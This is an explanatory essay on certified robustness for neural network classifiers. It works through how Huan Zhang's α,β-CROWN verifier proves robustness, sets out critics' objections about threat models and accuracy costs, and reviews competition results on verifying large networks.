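# Criticisms of certified robustness and how Huan Zhang's work bears on them

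## What a robustness certificate proves and how Huan Zhang's verifier computes it

Research on certified robustness tries to prove, rather than test, that a neural network gives the same answer when someone alters its input slightly. The work grew out of a weakness in image classifiers. An attacker can usually take a photograph that a network labels correctly and make it label the photograph wrongly with a change too small for a person to see. Researchers call the altered picture an adversarial example. A certificate is a proof that no adversarial example exists within a stated distance of the original.

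Huan Zhang leads the development of α,β-CROWN (also spelled alpha-beta-CROWN), a program that searches for such proofs. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) ranks it first among the tools that entered. Zhang and colleagues published the method at the core of α,β-CROWN in 2018, when he was a doctoral student at the University of California, Los Angeles. He finished his doctorate in 2020, worked at Carnegie Mellon University from 2021 to 2023 and then became an assistant professor at the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign, according to the university's page *Huan Zhang*.

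### What a certificate covers

Every certificate starts from a threat model, the set of changes that the proof allows the attacker to make. Most of the field uses an L_p ball, which contains all inputs x within a fixed distance ε of a given input x0:

‖x − x0‖_p ≤ ε

The subscript p specifies how to measure distance. Under the L_∞ norm, distance is the largest change to any single pixel, so a ball with ε = 2/255 lets the attacker change every pixel by up to two of its 255 brightness steps. The L_2 norm is straight-line distance, which limits the combined change across all pixels. With an L_2 radius of 1.0, the attacker could change one pixel by the full 255 steps, or a thousand pixels by 8 steps each.

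A specification is the exact statement to prove, and it consists of a region of inputs and a condition on the outputs. For a classifier, let f(x) be the network's score for the correct class minus its score for one other class. The specification is then f(x) > 0 for every x in the ball. Proving this for every other class proves that the label cannot change within the ball.

This guarantee is local. It covers one photograph at one radius, so each photograph needs its own proof. To assess a whole network, researchers run the verifier on a test set and compare clean accuracy with certified accuracy. Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test images that the network classifies correctly, and certified accuracy is the share that it classifies correctly with a certificate for the whole ball around them. For one network trained on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes,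 Ladner and colleagues report a clean accuracy of 83.54% and a certified accuracy of 66.04% at an L_∞ radius of 2/255. On 6.58% of the images, α,β-CROWN reached its 1,000-second limit without an answer.

### Attacking, proving and voting

The easiest way to gain some assurance about a network is to attack it. A common attack, projected gradient descent, repeatedly moves the input in the direction that most favours a wrong answer and pulls it back into the ball after each step. If the attack succeeds, the counterexample it finds proves that the network is not robust in that ball. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) point out in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* that a failed attack shows only that this attack found no counterexample, and that stronger attacks later broke many defences that had looked safe.

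Deterministic verifiers such as α,β-CROWN analyze all the inputs in the ball together. They compute a lower bound on f(x) that holds everywhere in the ball, and if that bound is positive, the proof is done. Such a verifier has to be sound, meaning that it never reports a false property as proved. It may also be complete, meaning that it always reaches a yes or a no if it has enough time. An incomplete verifier sometimes returns "unknown" for a true property.

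Randomized smoothing takes a different route and changes the classifier. Cohen and colleagues add random bell-curve noise of standard deviation σ to the image many times over, let the network label each noisy copy, and return the most common label. Suppose the network gives the winning label with probability at least p_A and any other label with probability at most p_B. They prove that the vote cannot change for any alteration with an L_2 length below

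R = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)),

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. With σ = 0.5, p_A = 0.9 and p_B = 0.1, the radius is about 0.64. The reason is geometric. Altering the image shifts the whole cloud of noisy copies, and a short shift leaves the old and new clouds mostly overlapping, so a label with a large majority in one cannot lose it in the other.

The theorem holds regardless of the network's internal structure, so it applies to networks of any size. In 2019 it gave a certified accuracy of 49% at radius 0.5 on ImageNet, a much harder image collection than CIFAR-10. But the certificate applies to the voting procedure, not the original network. It also holds only with high probability, because the method can't compute p_A and p_B exactly and has to estimate them from samples.

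### Linear bounds

A neural network alternates between two kinds of step. It forms weighted sums, which are easy to bound, and it passes each sum z through a fixed bent function, very often ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which replaces negative numbers with zero. Each such unit is a neuron. The bends cause nearly all the difficulty, and a network with two of them is enough to show how. Let

F(x) = 2.5 − ReLU(x1 + x2) − ReLU(x1 − x2).

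The task is to prove that F is positive whenever x1 and x2 both lie between −1 and 1. These inputs form a square, which is the L_∞ ball of radius 1 around the origin.

The crudest method computes the range of possible values at each step of the network, from input to output. Both sums lie between −2 and 2, so each ReLU lies between 0 and 2, and F is at least 2.5 − 2 − 2 = −1.5. This bound is correct but too loose to be useful, because the calculation allows both sums to equal 2 at once, which would require x1 = 2.

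CROWN, the method from Zhang's UCLA years, avoids much of this waste by keeping every bound as a formula in the inputs. In Zhang, Weng and colleagues (2018), *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions*, each neuron gets two straight lines, one that stays above the bent function and one that stays below it. If a ReLU's input z ranges from a negative number l to a positive number u, the upper line joins the two ends of the bend:

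ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l).

Here l = −2 and u = 2, so ReLU(z) ≤ 0.5z + 1. Both ReLUs enter F with a minus sign, so a lower bound on F needs the upper line for each:

F(x) ≥ 2.5 − [0.5(x1 + x2) + 1] − [0.5(x1 − x2) + 1] = 0.5 − x1.

The x2 terms have cancelled, which cannot happen with plain ranges. The smallest value of 0.5 − x1 on the square is −0.5, at x1 = 1. This bound is tighter than −1.5 but still negative, so a verifier that stopped here would have to return "unknown".

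In a deep network, CROWN works backwards from the output. At each layer it replaces every neuron with its upper or lower line, depending on the sign of the neuron's coefficient, until only the inputs remain. The result is a linear formula whose minimum over an L_p ball has a closed form, so this last step needs no search. CROWN computes the limits l and u for each neuron by applying the same procedure to the part of the network before it. Other nonlinear activation functions, such as the sigmoid and the hyperbolic tangent, need only their own pairs of lines. In 2018 Zhang and colleagues could bound a network of more than 10,000 neurons in about a minute on one processor core.

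### Tuning the slopes

When a ReLU is undecided, meaning its input z can fall on either side of zero, any line αz with α between 0 and 1 stays below it. The original CROWN set α to 1 if u was at least as large as |l| and to 0 otherwise. α-CROWN, introduced in *Fast and Complete* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2020), instead improves the slopes by gradient steps, the same technique that trains networks. Every α in the allowed range gives a true bound, so the tuning can stop at any time and the proof still holds.

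This doesn't improve the bound in the worked example, because that example uses only upper lines. It does help in a one-neuron case such as G(x) = ReLU(x) − 0.5x + 0.25, for x between −1 and 1. Replacing the ReLU with αx gives G(x) ≥ (α − 0.5)x + 0.25. At α = 0 or α = 1 the bound is −0.25, so the original rule, which sets α = 1 here, fails to prove that G is positive. At α = 0.5 the bound is 0.25, which is the exact minimum of G and proves that G is positive.

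In deeper networks, the slopes in early layers also affect the limits l and u in later layers, so tuning the slopes tightens the later lines too. Xu and colleagues found that this tuning could beat linear programming with fixed limits. Linear programming is the slower, general-purpose technique that earlier verifiers relied on.

### Splitting neurons

When tuned bounds are still too loose, the verifier uses branch and bound. It picks an undecided neuron and considers separately the cases where its input is negative and where it is not. The ReLU is linear in each case, since it outputs zero in the first and its input in the second.

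In the example, split on x1 + x2 first. If the sum is negative, the first ReLU vanishes, and the upper line for the second gives F ≥ 1.5 − 0.5x1 + 0.5x2, which is never below 0.5 on the square. That case is closed. If the sum is zero or more, the bound is 1.5 − 1.5x1 − 0.5x2, which still falls to −0.5, so the verifier has to split the second neuron as well. Three cases remain at the end:

| Case | Lower bound on F | Smallest value on the square |
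|---|---|---|
| x1 + x2 < 0 | 1.5 − 0.5x1 + 0.5x2 | 0.5 |
| x1 + x2 ≥ 0 and x1 − x2 < 0 | 2.5 − x1 − x2 | 0.5 |
| x1 + x2 ≥ 0 and x1 − x2 ≥ 0 | 2.5 − 2x1 | 0.5 |

So F is at least 0.5 everywhere on the square. It equals 0.5 at x1 = x2 = 1, so 0.5 is the true minimum.

Each minimum in the table's right-hand column is computed over the entire square, ignoring the condition in the left-hand column. This made no difference here, but it matters a good deal in larger networks. *Beta-CROWN* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) restores the conditions with little extra computation.

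Their idea is easiest to see on the expression 0.5 − x1. Over the whole square it falls to −0.5. Now restrict it to the part where x1 + x2 and x1 − x2 are both negative. Adding the two conditions shows that x1 is negative there, so the expression must exceed 0.5, but a method that ignores the conditions cannot know this. β-CROWN multiplies each sum by a number β ≥ 0 and adds the result to the expression. Inside the restricted region the sums are negative, so the addition can only lower the value, and any lower bound on the new expression is valid for the old one. With both multipliers at 0.5,

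0.5 − x1 + 0.5(x1 + x2) + 0.5(x1 − x2) = 0.5,

and the bound rises from −0.5 to 0.5. As with the slopes, any non-negative β is safe, and gradient steps find good values.

The multipliers also help the verifier detect combinations of splits that contradict each other and so describe no input. Xu and colleagues proved that branch and bound with the older linear bounds can fail to rule out these empty cases even after splitting every neuron, so their verifier had to solve a linear program to detect them. In β-CROWN, the bound for an empty case can grow without limit as the multipliers increase, so the verifier can discard the case. Wang and colleagues proved that the resulting procedure is sound and complete.

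How much this adds depends on the network, but it can make an otherwise useless verifier usable. On one network for handwritten digits, plain linear bounds certified 1.0% of 200 test images. β-CROWN with branch and bound certified 70.5%, and an attack showed that no verifier could have certified more than 76.5%. On a deep CIFAR-10 network, an older verifier built on linear programming averaged 2,751 seconds per problem and hit its one-hour limit on 39% of them. β-CROWN, using the same rule for choosing which neuron to split, averaged about 6 seconds and finished them all. Part of that speedup comes from hardware, since β-CROWN runs on graphics processors and the older verifier did not.

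Even so, with k undecided neurons, branch and bound can require up to 2^k cases in the worst case, which is more than a billion at k = 30. Complete verification is also NP-hard, so a method that was fast on every instance would yield fast methods for a very large family of other hard problems. In practice, speed depends on closing cases early, as happened in the first row of the table.

The full program therefore tries the fastest steps first. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026), a tutorial from Zhang's group, describes the usual order: an attack to look for a counterexample, then a single pass of bounds, then branch and bound until the time runs out. The answer is "verified", "falsified" or "unknown". For problems with few inputs, the program can split the input region instead of neurons, processing tens of thousands of pieces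 at once. F can be a classifier's margin or any other formula built from operations for which the program has linear bounds.

### The proof and the running program

A certificate is a theorem about a mathematical function, which the software running in a vehicle may not compute exactly. *TorchLean* (George, Cruden and colleagues, 2026), which Zhang co-authored, lists several ways the two can differ. Converting a trained network into the format that a verifier reads can lose parts of its behaviour. Most verifiers treat numbers as exact, but hardware rounds them. A mistake in how the software pads an image can produce a valid certificate for the wrong computation.

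Rounding should rarely overturn a bound as far from zero as the 0.5 in the worked example, but it can decide the answer when the bound is close to zero. The competition's organisers have faced this problem in judging. Under their 2026 rules, a tool whose counterexample misses the required output by no more than 0.0001 still gets full points, but the counterexample does not count against another tool's claim of proof.

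A verifier can also have bugs in its code even when its method is sound. *SoundnessBench* (2024) tests for such bugs with a set of networks containing planted counterexamples that common attacks miss, so any verifier that reports "verified" on them is wrong. It exposed bugs in leading verifiers. Zhang's team proposed a version of it for the 2026 competition, where the organisers counted one answer from α,β-CROWN and 94 from a rival, NeuralSAT, as incorrect or lacking a valid counterexample.

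George and colleagues propose checking certificates in Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs, so that users don't have to trust the verifier that produced the certificates. Lean does not check the GPU code that runs the network.

### Zhang's aim and the critics' objections

In Schmidt Sciences' *Community Perspective*, an interview with the organisation behind his AI2050 fellowship, Zhang called verification "essential" for an aircraft or a medical device, because of safety needs or regulation, but "an overkill" for advertising and product recommendation. He expects a carmaker to run the verifier before a car goes on sale, much as it tests its other software. The properties he has in mind include fairness as well as resistance to small changes. In Wyllie (2024), *Zhang team reaches new heights in neural network verification*, he named self-driving vehicles, medical diagnosis and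 financial trading as the settings where guarantees matter most. He did not give chatbots as an example in either source.

Zhang seems not to have answered critics of certified robustness point by point, so readers must largely infer his response from his papers. The critics make four main objections. The first is that verifiers cannot handle the largest models, especially language models. The second is that most certificates cover small L_p changes to an input, which real attackers don't limit themselves to. The third is that training a network to be easier to verify lowers its accuracy on clean inputs. The fourth is that most harms from AI systems have little to do with small input changes.

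## Whether certificates for small perturbations protect real systems, and what they cost in accuracy

An L_p certificate helps only against attackers whose perturbations stay inside the certified ball. Nearly every defence paper that Gilmer, Adams and colleagues surveyed in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018) assumed that the attacker receives a randomly drawn image and may change it by at most ε. The researchers looked for a real product or service that someone would attack under those rules.

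### Attackers with more freedom

Gilmer and colleagues sorted attackers by what they are free to submit, and gave examples where they could find them:

| Restriction on the attacker | Example |
|---|---|
| The change to a given item must be invisible | None found |
| The content of a given item must survive | Streaming a pay-per-view boxing match past a copyright filter |
| The input must not look suspicious | A disguise that gets a banned person past a face-recognition camera and the guards |
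| The input must carry a payload | Spam, or malware that still has to run |
| None | Unlocking a stolen phone that uses face recognition |

For the first row, they "were unable to find a compelling example that required indistinguishability". An attacker may well prefer a subtle change, because it is easier to deny and may go unnoticed for longer. But if the subtle change fails, the attacker can still make a larger one. For example, people who stream stolen boxing matches crop the picture or film a television screen, and their viewers put up with it.

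Defence papers most often used the example of a stop sign altered to fool a self-driving car. Gilmer and colleagues pointed out that a vandal could put a bag over the sign or knock it down, which takes no knowledge of machine learning and works in any light. Signs also blow over in the wind, so the car needs a way to cope with a missing sign however good its classifier is.

The ball is also a poor model of what people notice. Moving a picture sideways by one pixel is almost invisible, but it changes pixels by 100 steps at an edge where the brightness jumps by 100 steps. The usual CIFAR-10 benchmarks allow changes of 2 or 8 steps. Enlarging ε doesn't solve this, because a larger ball also includes pictures that look plainly different from the original.

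Part of the 2018 critique by Gilmer and colleagues does not apply to certified defences. They counted 18 defences that stronger attacks had shown to be less robust than reported, and an attack cannot disprove a correct certificate. Their question about who the attacker is also applies to certified defences, because a certificate for perturbations of up to 8/255 does not cover an attacker who uses a sticker.

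### The case for L_p certificates

The fullest defence of this research is by Mangal, Leino and colleagues (2023), in *Is Certifying ℓp Robustness Still Worthwhile?* They concede that real attackers don't limit themselves to perturbations inside the L_p ball, and that few practitioners use certified defences. They claim that L_p robustness is a "minimal requirement" for using a model safely where security is critical, but they don't argue that a certificate is enough.

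Attackers with more freedom can also make small changes, so a network that fails against small changes fails against these attackers too. Mangal and colleagues add that the methods carry over to other kinds of change. Rotating a photograph can change its pixels far more than a small perturbation does, but the angle of rotation is a single number, so a verifier can check a range of angles instead. They also doubt that anyone could define "looks the same to a person" precisely enough to prove things about it. A second network could judge similarity, but an attacker might fool both networks at once.

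This is a better answer to the charge that L_p research is worthless than to Gilmer's question about priorities. An attacker with several methods loses little when a defender blocks the one that requires the most expertise. The physical attacks that Mangal and colleagues cite as security problems include patterned eyeglass frames, printed T-shirts and patches on stop signs. These attacks typically make large changes to a limited area, which a small L_∞ ball does not allow.

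The case for certificates seems stronger where there is no attacker. A certificate holds for every input change up to a set size, including sensor noise, and Zhang's examples of cars and medical devices involve sensors. Mangal and colleagues cite early evidence that vision models tend to be more accurate on inputs where they are robust, and that more accurate models can support stronger safety proofs for the systems that use them.

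### Certified but wrong

Even if every attacker obeyed the limit, a certified label could still be wrong, because a certificate proves only that the label is the same throughout a ball around the input. For example, a classifier that labels every image "cat" has a certificate of unlimited radius on every input.

Certified accuracy guards against this by counting only correctly labelled images. The cat classifier would score 10% on CIFAR-10, which has ten classes of equal size. But calculating it requires the true labels, which a system in use doesn't have.

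A verifier can also certify an input that an attacker has already changed. Suppose a network reads a single number and answers "stop" above zero and "go" below it. The true input is 0.3, so the right answer is "stop", but an attacker changes the input to −0.7. The network answers "go" for every number within 0.5 of −0.7, so the verifier will issue a valid certificate for the wrong answer at radius 0.5.

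Mangal and colleagues prove that an attack cannot change the label if the system answers only when it can certify the input it received at radius ε, and the attacker cannot move an input further than ε. Under those conditions, the original input lies inside the certified ball and so has the same label. In the example, the attacker broke the second condition by moving the input 1.0. To change the label and still pass the check, an attacker must move an input that starts 0.3 from the boundary by more than 0.8, which is 0.3 to reach the boundary and 0.5 to get far enough past it. Without the check, any move of more than 0.3 across the boundary would have been enough.

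The theorem covers an attacked input if the attacker respects the limit, but Gilmer and colleagues doubted that attackers would. It does not help with inputs that the network would mislabel even without an attack.

The check can also be exploited. Leino and colleagues (2022) showed in *Degradation Attacks on Certifiably Robust Neural Networks* that an attacker can use small changes to make such a system reject inputs it would have classified correctly. For example, an input 0.7 from the decision boundary passes the check at radius 0.5. If an attacker moves it 0.4 closer to the boundary, it is still classified correctly but fails the check, because it is now only 0.3 away. To be safe from this attack at radius ε, an input has to lie more than 2ε from the boundary.

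Mangal and colleagues consider methods based on linear bounds, which include Zhang's verifier, too slow to run on each input as it arrives. They favour networks with a known Lipschitz constant, a cap on how fast the output can change as the input changes. The system can then compute a safe radius from this cap and the winning class's lead, without a search. They also call work that only certifies finished networks "overly narrow", a description that fits Zhang's example of a carmaker running the verifier before a car goes on sale.

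### What a test score says about new inputs

For certification before deployment, Mangal and colleagues instead prove that certified accuracy is a lower bound on accuracy under any attack that stays in the ball. The proof assumes that inputs with different true labels lie at least 2ε apart and that the true label never changes within a ball. The bound uses certified accuracy over the whole population of inputs, which a test set only estimates. With 10,000 test images, a standard inequality limits the chance of overestimating it by more than about 1.2 percentage points to 5%.

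All of this depends on new inputs coming from the same source as the test images. In *The Limitations of Adversarial Training and the Blind-Spot Attack* (2019), Zhang and colleagues had already found that adversarial training, which trains a network on attacked images, protected less well as inputs moved away from the training data. They rescaled and shifted the pixel values of test images, which left the pictures easy to recognise and the networks' answers correct. Small perturbations of these altered pictures then fooled networks that had resisted the same kind of attack on ordinary test images.

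Zhang and his coauthors also found blind spots in networks with certified training. This did not invalidate any certificate, since each one covers only the small region around its own input. But it supports the critics on this point, because it shows that a high score on test images does not necessarily carry over to other pictures, such as those taken in unfamiliar light.

### Why loose bounds weaken a network

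Most networks that verifiers can certify are certifiable because of certified training, which penalises a network when its guaranteed bounds are poor. These bounds are usually looser than the network's true worst case, so certified training also penalises networks that are in fact robust.

The worked example from the previous section shows the effect. Put a strength c in front of each ReLU:

F(x) = 2.5 − c·ReLU(x1 + x2) − c·ReLU(x1 − x2).

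The network responds more strongly to its input as c grows. On the square where both inputs lie between −1 and 1, the true minimum of F is 2.5 − 2c, so the network is robust for any c below 1.25. CROWN's linear bounds give a lower bound of 2.5 − 3c, which is positive only for c below about 0.83. Plain ranges give 2.5 − 4c, which is positive only for c below 0.625. Training against plain ranges would therefore limit c to half of what robustness allows. In a large network, such limits leave less capacity for telling similar classes apart.

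Training can also tighten the bounds by making undecided neurons stay either active or inactive throughout the perturbation ball, so that they need no approximation. But a network with no undecided neurons is linear throughout the ball, which limits how complicated its decision boundaries can be.

Training with tighter bounds often produces networks that are no better than those trained with looser ones. Jovanović and Balunović (2021), in *On the Paradox of Certified Training*, traced this to two other properties of the bounds, continuity and sensitivity. The original CROWN rule lacks continuity because it switches the slope of a neuron's lower line between 0 and 1, so a tiny change in the weights can make the bound jump. These jumps interfere with training, which changes the weights in small steps. Plain ranges are loose, but they change smoothly with the weights.

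Zhang and colleagues' CROWN-IBP (2020) was a compromise between the two. The method of plain ranges, usually called interval bound propagation (IBP), gives very loose bounds early in training, which made training unstable. CROWN-IBP computes the ranges of the inner neurons with IBP, then makes one backward pass with CROWN's linear bounds to get a tighter limit on the output. This made training steadier and kept most of IBP's speed.

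### The cost as researchers measured it in 2022 and 2023

Certified training still produced much weaker classifiers. In *Certified Defences Hurt Generalisation*, De Bartolomeis, Clarysse and colleagues (2022) argued that it gave worse accuracy and fairness than defences without guarantees and, surprisingly, worse robustness, which it is meant to improve.

In *How robust accuracy suffers from certified training with convex relaxations* (2023), the same researchers trained networks with four certified methods, including CROWN-IBP, and compared the best result with adversarial training. They attacked all the networks with AutoAttack, a standard set of strong attacks. On CIFAR-10, the certified networks' error rates were up to 25 percentage points higher on clean images and up to 15 points higher under attack. On Tiny ImageNet, a harder dataset, the gaps reached 35 and 20 points. The exception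 was MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, where the best certified method beat adversarial training under L_∞ attacks.

Mangal and colleagues dispute that such a cost is unavoidable. They argue that if inputs with different labels lie at least 2ε apart, some function classifies them all correctly and robustly and is easy to certify with a Lipschitz check. They admit that finding this function may take a larger network and that its existence doesn't make it easy to learn.

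De Bartolomeis and colleagues tested certified training on synthetic data, with two classes on two spheres, one inside the other. The spheres were 20 apart and perturbations were at most 5, so a perfect robust classifier exists because the balls around the two classes cannot touch. Yet with the same small network, certified training had an error rate up to 25 points higher than adversarial training on clean inputs and up to 45 points higher under attack. The theorem is correct, but the training methods of the time did not find the function it proves to exist. The researchers attribute the extra errors to undecided neurons, which have the loosest bounds and become more numerous as the task gets harder.

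### The cost in 2026

Newer methods rely on loose bounds much less. One of them, MTL-IBP, minimises

(1 − w) · (loss on an attacked image) + w · (loss computed from the IBP bound).

This mixture guarantees nothing in itself, so a verifier has to prove robustness after training. De Palma (2026), in *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers*, sets w to 0.004 for a radius of 2/255 and to 0.5 for 8/255. At the small radius, the network therefore learns almost entirely from attacks, and branch and bound has to supply the proof. A stronger verifier can certify networks trained with less emphasis on being easy to bound, which is probably the most important way in which Zhang's verifiers bear on the accuracy objection.

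De Palma also trains the certified network to imitate the internal features of an adversarially trained network, called the teacher. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma, 2026) presents AD-CERT, which trains the network to imitate the teacher's predictions instead and uses α,β-CROWN for the proofs. The table gives percentages on CIFAR-10 and lists De Palma's method by its name, CC-Dist.

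| Training method | Clean, 2/255 | Certified, 2/255 | Clean, 8/255 | Certified, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CROWN-IBP, as later researchers tuned it | 67.60 | 53.97 | 48.25 | 32.59 |
| SortNet, a special Lipschitz design | 67.72 | 56.94 | 54.84 | 40.39 |
| CC-Dist | 81.55 | 64.60 | 55.13 | 35.52 |
| AD-CERT | 79.21 | 65.08 | 53.69 | 35.84 |
| Adversarial training alone (AD-CERT's teacher) | 88.67 | about 0 | 73.55 | about 0 |

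At 2/255, the competition network from the previous section scores slightly higher on both measures than any certified method in the table. Common network designs trained without a defence reach about 95% accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 images, though they are usually larger than the seven-layer networks used for most of the table.

At 2/255, methods have improved a lot since CROWN-IBP, gaining about 14 points of clean accuracy and 11 of certified accuracy. At 8/255, the newer methods have gained only about three points of certified accuracy, and SortNet remains well ahead of them. De Palma suspects that ReLU networks may have fundamental limits at this radius. Some of the apparent progress may also come from tuning, because De Palma followed the field's custom of choosing settings on the same images used for the final score, which tends to inflate it. *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based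 Certified Training* (2026) compared the methods across many settings and found that at 8/255 plain IBP was still best for users who put clean accuracy first.

"About 0" in the bottom row of the table means that almost no images could be certified, not that attacks succeed. Melis and colleagues found that 72.41% of test images survived AutoAttack on the 2/255 teacher, against 68.39% on the certified network. But α,β-CROWN could not certify any of the first ten images for the teacher within 1,000 seconds each. The teacher's true robust accuracy could therefore lie almost anywhere below 72.41%, while the certified network's must lie between 65.08% and 68.39%.

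The certified network therefore does worse on clean images and against the best attacks in the test, but it protects against attacks that nobody has found yet. How much this protection is worth depends on how often attacks happen. If all errors count equally and, in the worst case, every future attack on the teacher succeeds, the figures from Melis and colleagues imply that the teacher still makes fewer errors overall as long as attackers tamper with less than about 13% of inputs at 2/255, or about 36% at 8/255.

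Some errors do more harm than others, and attackers will choose the moments when a mistake does the most harm. That favours certificates in the safety-critical settings Zhang names. But even at 2/255, about 35% of test images are not both correctly classified and certified. A carmaker that ran the verifier before sale would learn this figure, but would still have to decide what the car should do when it meets such an image on the road.

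## Whether verification can reach large models, including language models

Most of the CIFAR-10 networks compared above have seven layers, and α,β-CROWN still fails to determine within 1,000 seconds whether they are robust on some images. Large language models have billions of parameters, the numbers set during training. Critics doubt that verification can scale to them, because exact verification is hard in principle and the faster bounds used instead are loose.

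### Why exact verification is hard

Exact verification of ReLU networks is NP-complete. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (Vorobyov and Ilyushin, 2026) traces this result to the 2017 paper on Reluplex, an early verifier. The proof turns 3-SAT problems into networks. 3-SAT is the problem of deciding whether some choice of true and false values satisfies a list of conditions, each on three variables.

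Most computer scientists doubt that any verifier can be fast on every network, but nobody has proved that none can, let alone that verification needs exponential time. The 2^k cases mentioned earlier are the worst case for branch and bound, which is only one search method. NP-completeness also concerns the hardest possible networks, and trained networks may be easier to verify.

Cheap bounds avoid the search, but there is a limit to how tight they can get. Take the example from the first section again:

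F(x) = 2.5 − ReLU(x1 + x2) − ReLU(x1 − x2), with x1 and x2 between −1 and 1.

CROWN's lines gave a lower bound of −0.5, although the true minimum is 0.5, and no other choice of lines would improve it. At x1 = 1 and x2 = 0, both sums equal 1 and both neurons output 1. But the tightest upper line for either neuron alone still allows an output of 1.5, and two outputs of 1.5 give F = −0.5. A method that bounds each neuron separately cannot rule out that pair.

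Salman, Yang, Huan Zhang and colleagues (2019) showed in *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* that a family of fast verifiers, including CROWN, approximates the same kind of linear program, which relaxes each neuron separately. They then used more than 22 CPU-years to solve that program exactly for MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks. Even the exact solutions closed little of the gap between what verifiers could prove and what attacks could break. Better slopes or faster hardware would therefore not have been enough for these methods to close the gap. To do that, a verifier has to split cases or consider several neurons together.

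### Linking neurons together

One way to link neurons is a cutting plane, an extra inequality that holds for the real network but excludes some of the impossible combinations. In the example, call the two ReLU outputs r1 and r2. Everywhere on the square,

r1 + r2 ≤ 1 + x1.

At x1 = 1, this rules out the pair 1.5 and 1.5 and raises the lower bound on F from −0.5 to the exact minimum, 0.5.

GCP-CROWN, which Zhang, Wang and colleagues presented in *General Cutting Planes for Bound-Propagation-Based Neural Network Verification* (2022), lets bound propagation use any cutting-plane inequality. It gets these inequalities from a general-purpose optimisation solver that runs on the CPU while branch and bound runs on the GPU. On the oval21 benchmark, it verified twice as many instances as the best tool in the 2021 competition.

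That solver is too slow for large networks. *Scalable Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-bound Inferred Cutting Planes* (2024), by Zhou, Brix and colleagues including Zhang, introduces BICCOS, which takes its inequalities from the search instead. Suppose branch and bound has proved the property for every input that makes neurons A and B both active. Any counterexample must then leave at least one of them inactive, and the rest of the search can use that fact. The team found hundreds of useful cuts this way and verified more instances, including on networks too large for the solver's cuts.

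Clip-and-Verify gets more out of bounds that the verifier has already computed. The first bound in the example was 0.5 − x1, which is positive wherever x1 is below 0.5. Three quarters of the square therefore needs no more work, and the verifier can clip it off. On the remaining strip both sums lie between −0.5 and 2, so the upper line for each ReLU tightens to 0.8z + 0.4, and

F(x) ≥ 1.7 − 1.6x1,

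which is never below 0.1. The proof is complete without a single split, where branch and bound needed three cases. In Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, Zhang's team reports that clipping cut both problem size and total running time by more than half on proofs about the stability of controllers.

The remaining method deals with L_2 balls, where bounding neurons separately gives especially loose results. Take 100 numbers whose squares sum to at most 1. Any one of them can reach 1, so a verifier that bounds each separately can only conclude that their sum is at most 100. The true maximum is 10, reached when every number is 0.1. Semidefinite programming accounts for this coupling between the numbers, but the computation it requires grows with the cube of the problem's size. Chen (2025), in *SDP-CROWN*, a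 master's thesis that Zhang supervised, builds the coupling into a linear bound by adding a few parameters per layer. The new bound can be up to √n times tighter, or 10 times in this example, where n is 100. Chen ran it on networks with up to 65,000 neurons and 2.47 million parameters.

### What the competition results show about size

α,β-CROWN won the 2026 competition's main track with 2,344.0 points. Vibecheck, which a Stony Brook team wrote in two months with an AI coding assistant, came second with 2,278.6. A year earlier α,β-CROWN had come first of seven ranked tools, with NeuralSAT second, so its lead now is over a different and very new rival.

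It settled 3,164 of the 3,373 instances in the 2026 main track, 1,982 with proofs and the rest with counterexamples. The organisers' baseline tool, SuperSimple, which runs only an attack, then CROWN, then α-CROWN, produced 544 proofs. SuperSimple ran without a graphics card, which explains part of the difference, but splitting and cutting planes probably explain much of it.

Settling 94% of a benchmark set is not the same as being able to verify 94% of the networks people use. Those who propose a benchmark choose the networks, the properties and the time limits, and the entrants vote on what goes into the main track. Parameter counts are a poor guide to difficulty too, as a few of the networks that Ladner and colleagues list make plain:

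| Network | Parameters | Inputs that can vary | Property |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16, a photograph classifier | 138 million | up to 150,528 | Same label after changes to anything from one pixel to all |
| Image generator joined to a distance estimator | 0.5 to 68 million | 5 | Generated picture shows a vehicle at about the requested distance |
| Two-level lattice networks | 17,000 to 67 million | 2 | Output stays on one side of a randomly chosen number |
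| CIFAR-100 classifiers | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 3,072 | Same label after small changes |
| Vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 3,072 | Same label after changes of up to 1/255 |

VGG-16, also in the 2025 set, is the largest network. But when an attacker may change only one pixel, nearly all of the 150,528 inputs stay fixed, and many neurons cannot switch between active and inactive. A lattice network with 67 million parameters has only two inputs, so a verifier can cut the input square into small pieces.

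The vision transformers have about a thousandth as many parameters as the largest lattice networks. Zhang's team proposed them because they are hard to verify, but had to keep them narrow and only two or three layers deep, and replace one standard operation with an easier one. The transformers classify about 60% of clean images correctly. The team removed every image that an attack could cause them to misclassify or that a basic CROWN-like method could easily certify.

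Computing bounds for a large network is now feasible. *Fast and Scalable Abstract Interpretation for Deep Neural Networks* (2026) tests fast bounding methods on networks including two image networks with 2.94 million and 13.6 million neurons. Such bounds may still be too loose to prove anything useful. Memory is also a constraint, because α,β-CROWN normally has to fit a network and all its bounds on one graphics card. Vorobyov and Ilyushin split the network's weights across two cards, which cut peak memory by 34–39% on wide networks and left the bounds identical to the last bit. However, their method does not split the tuned slopes, which took up more memory than the weights during branch and bound.

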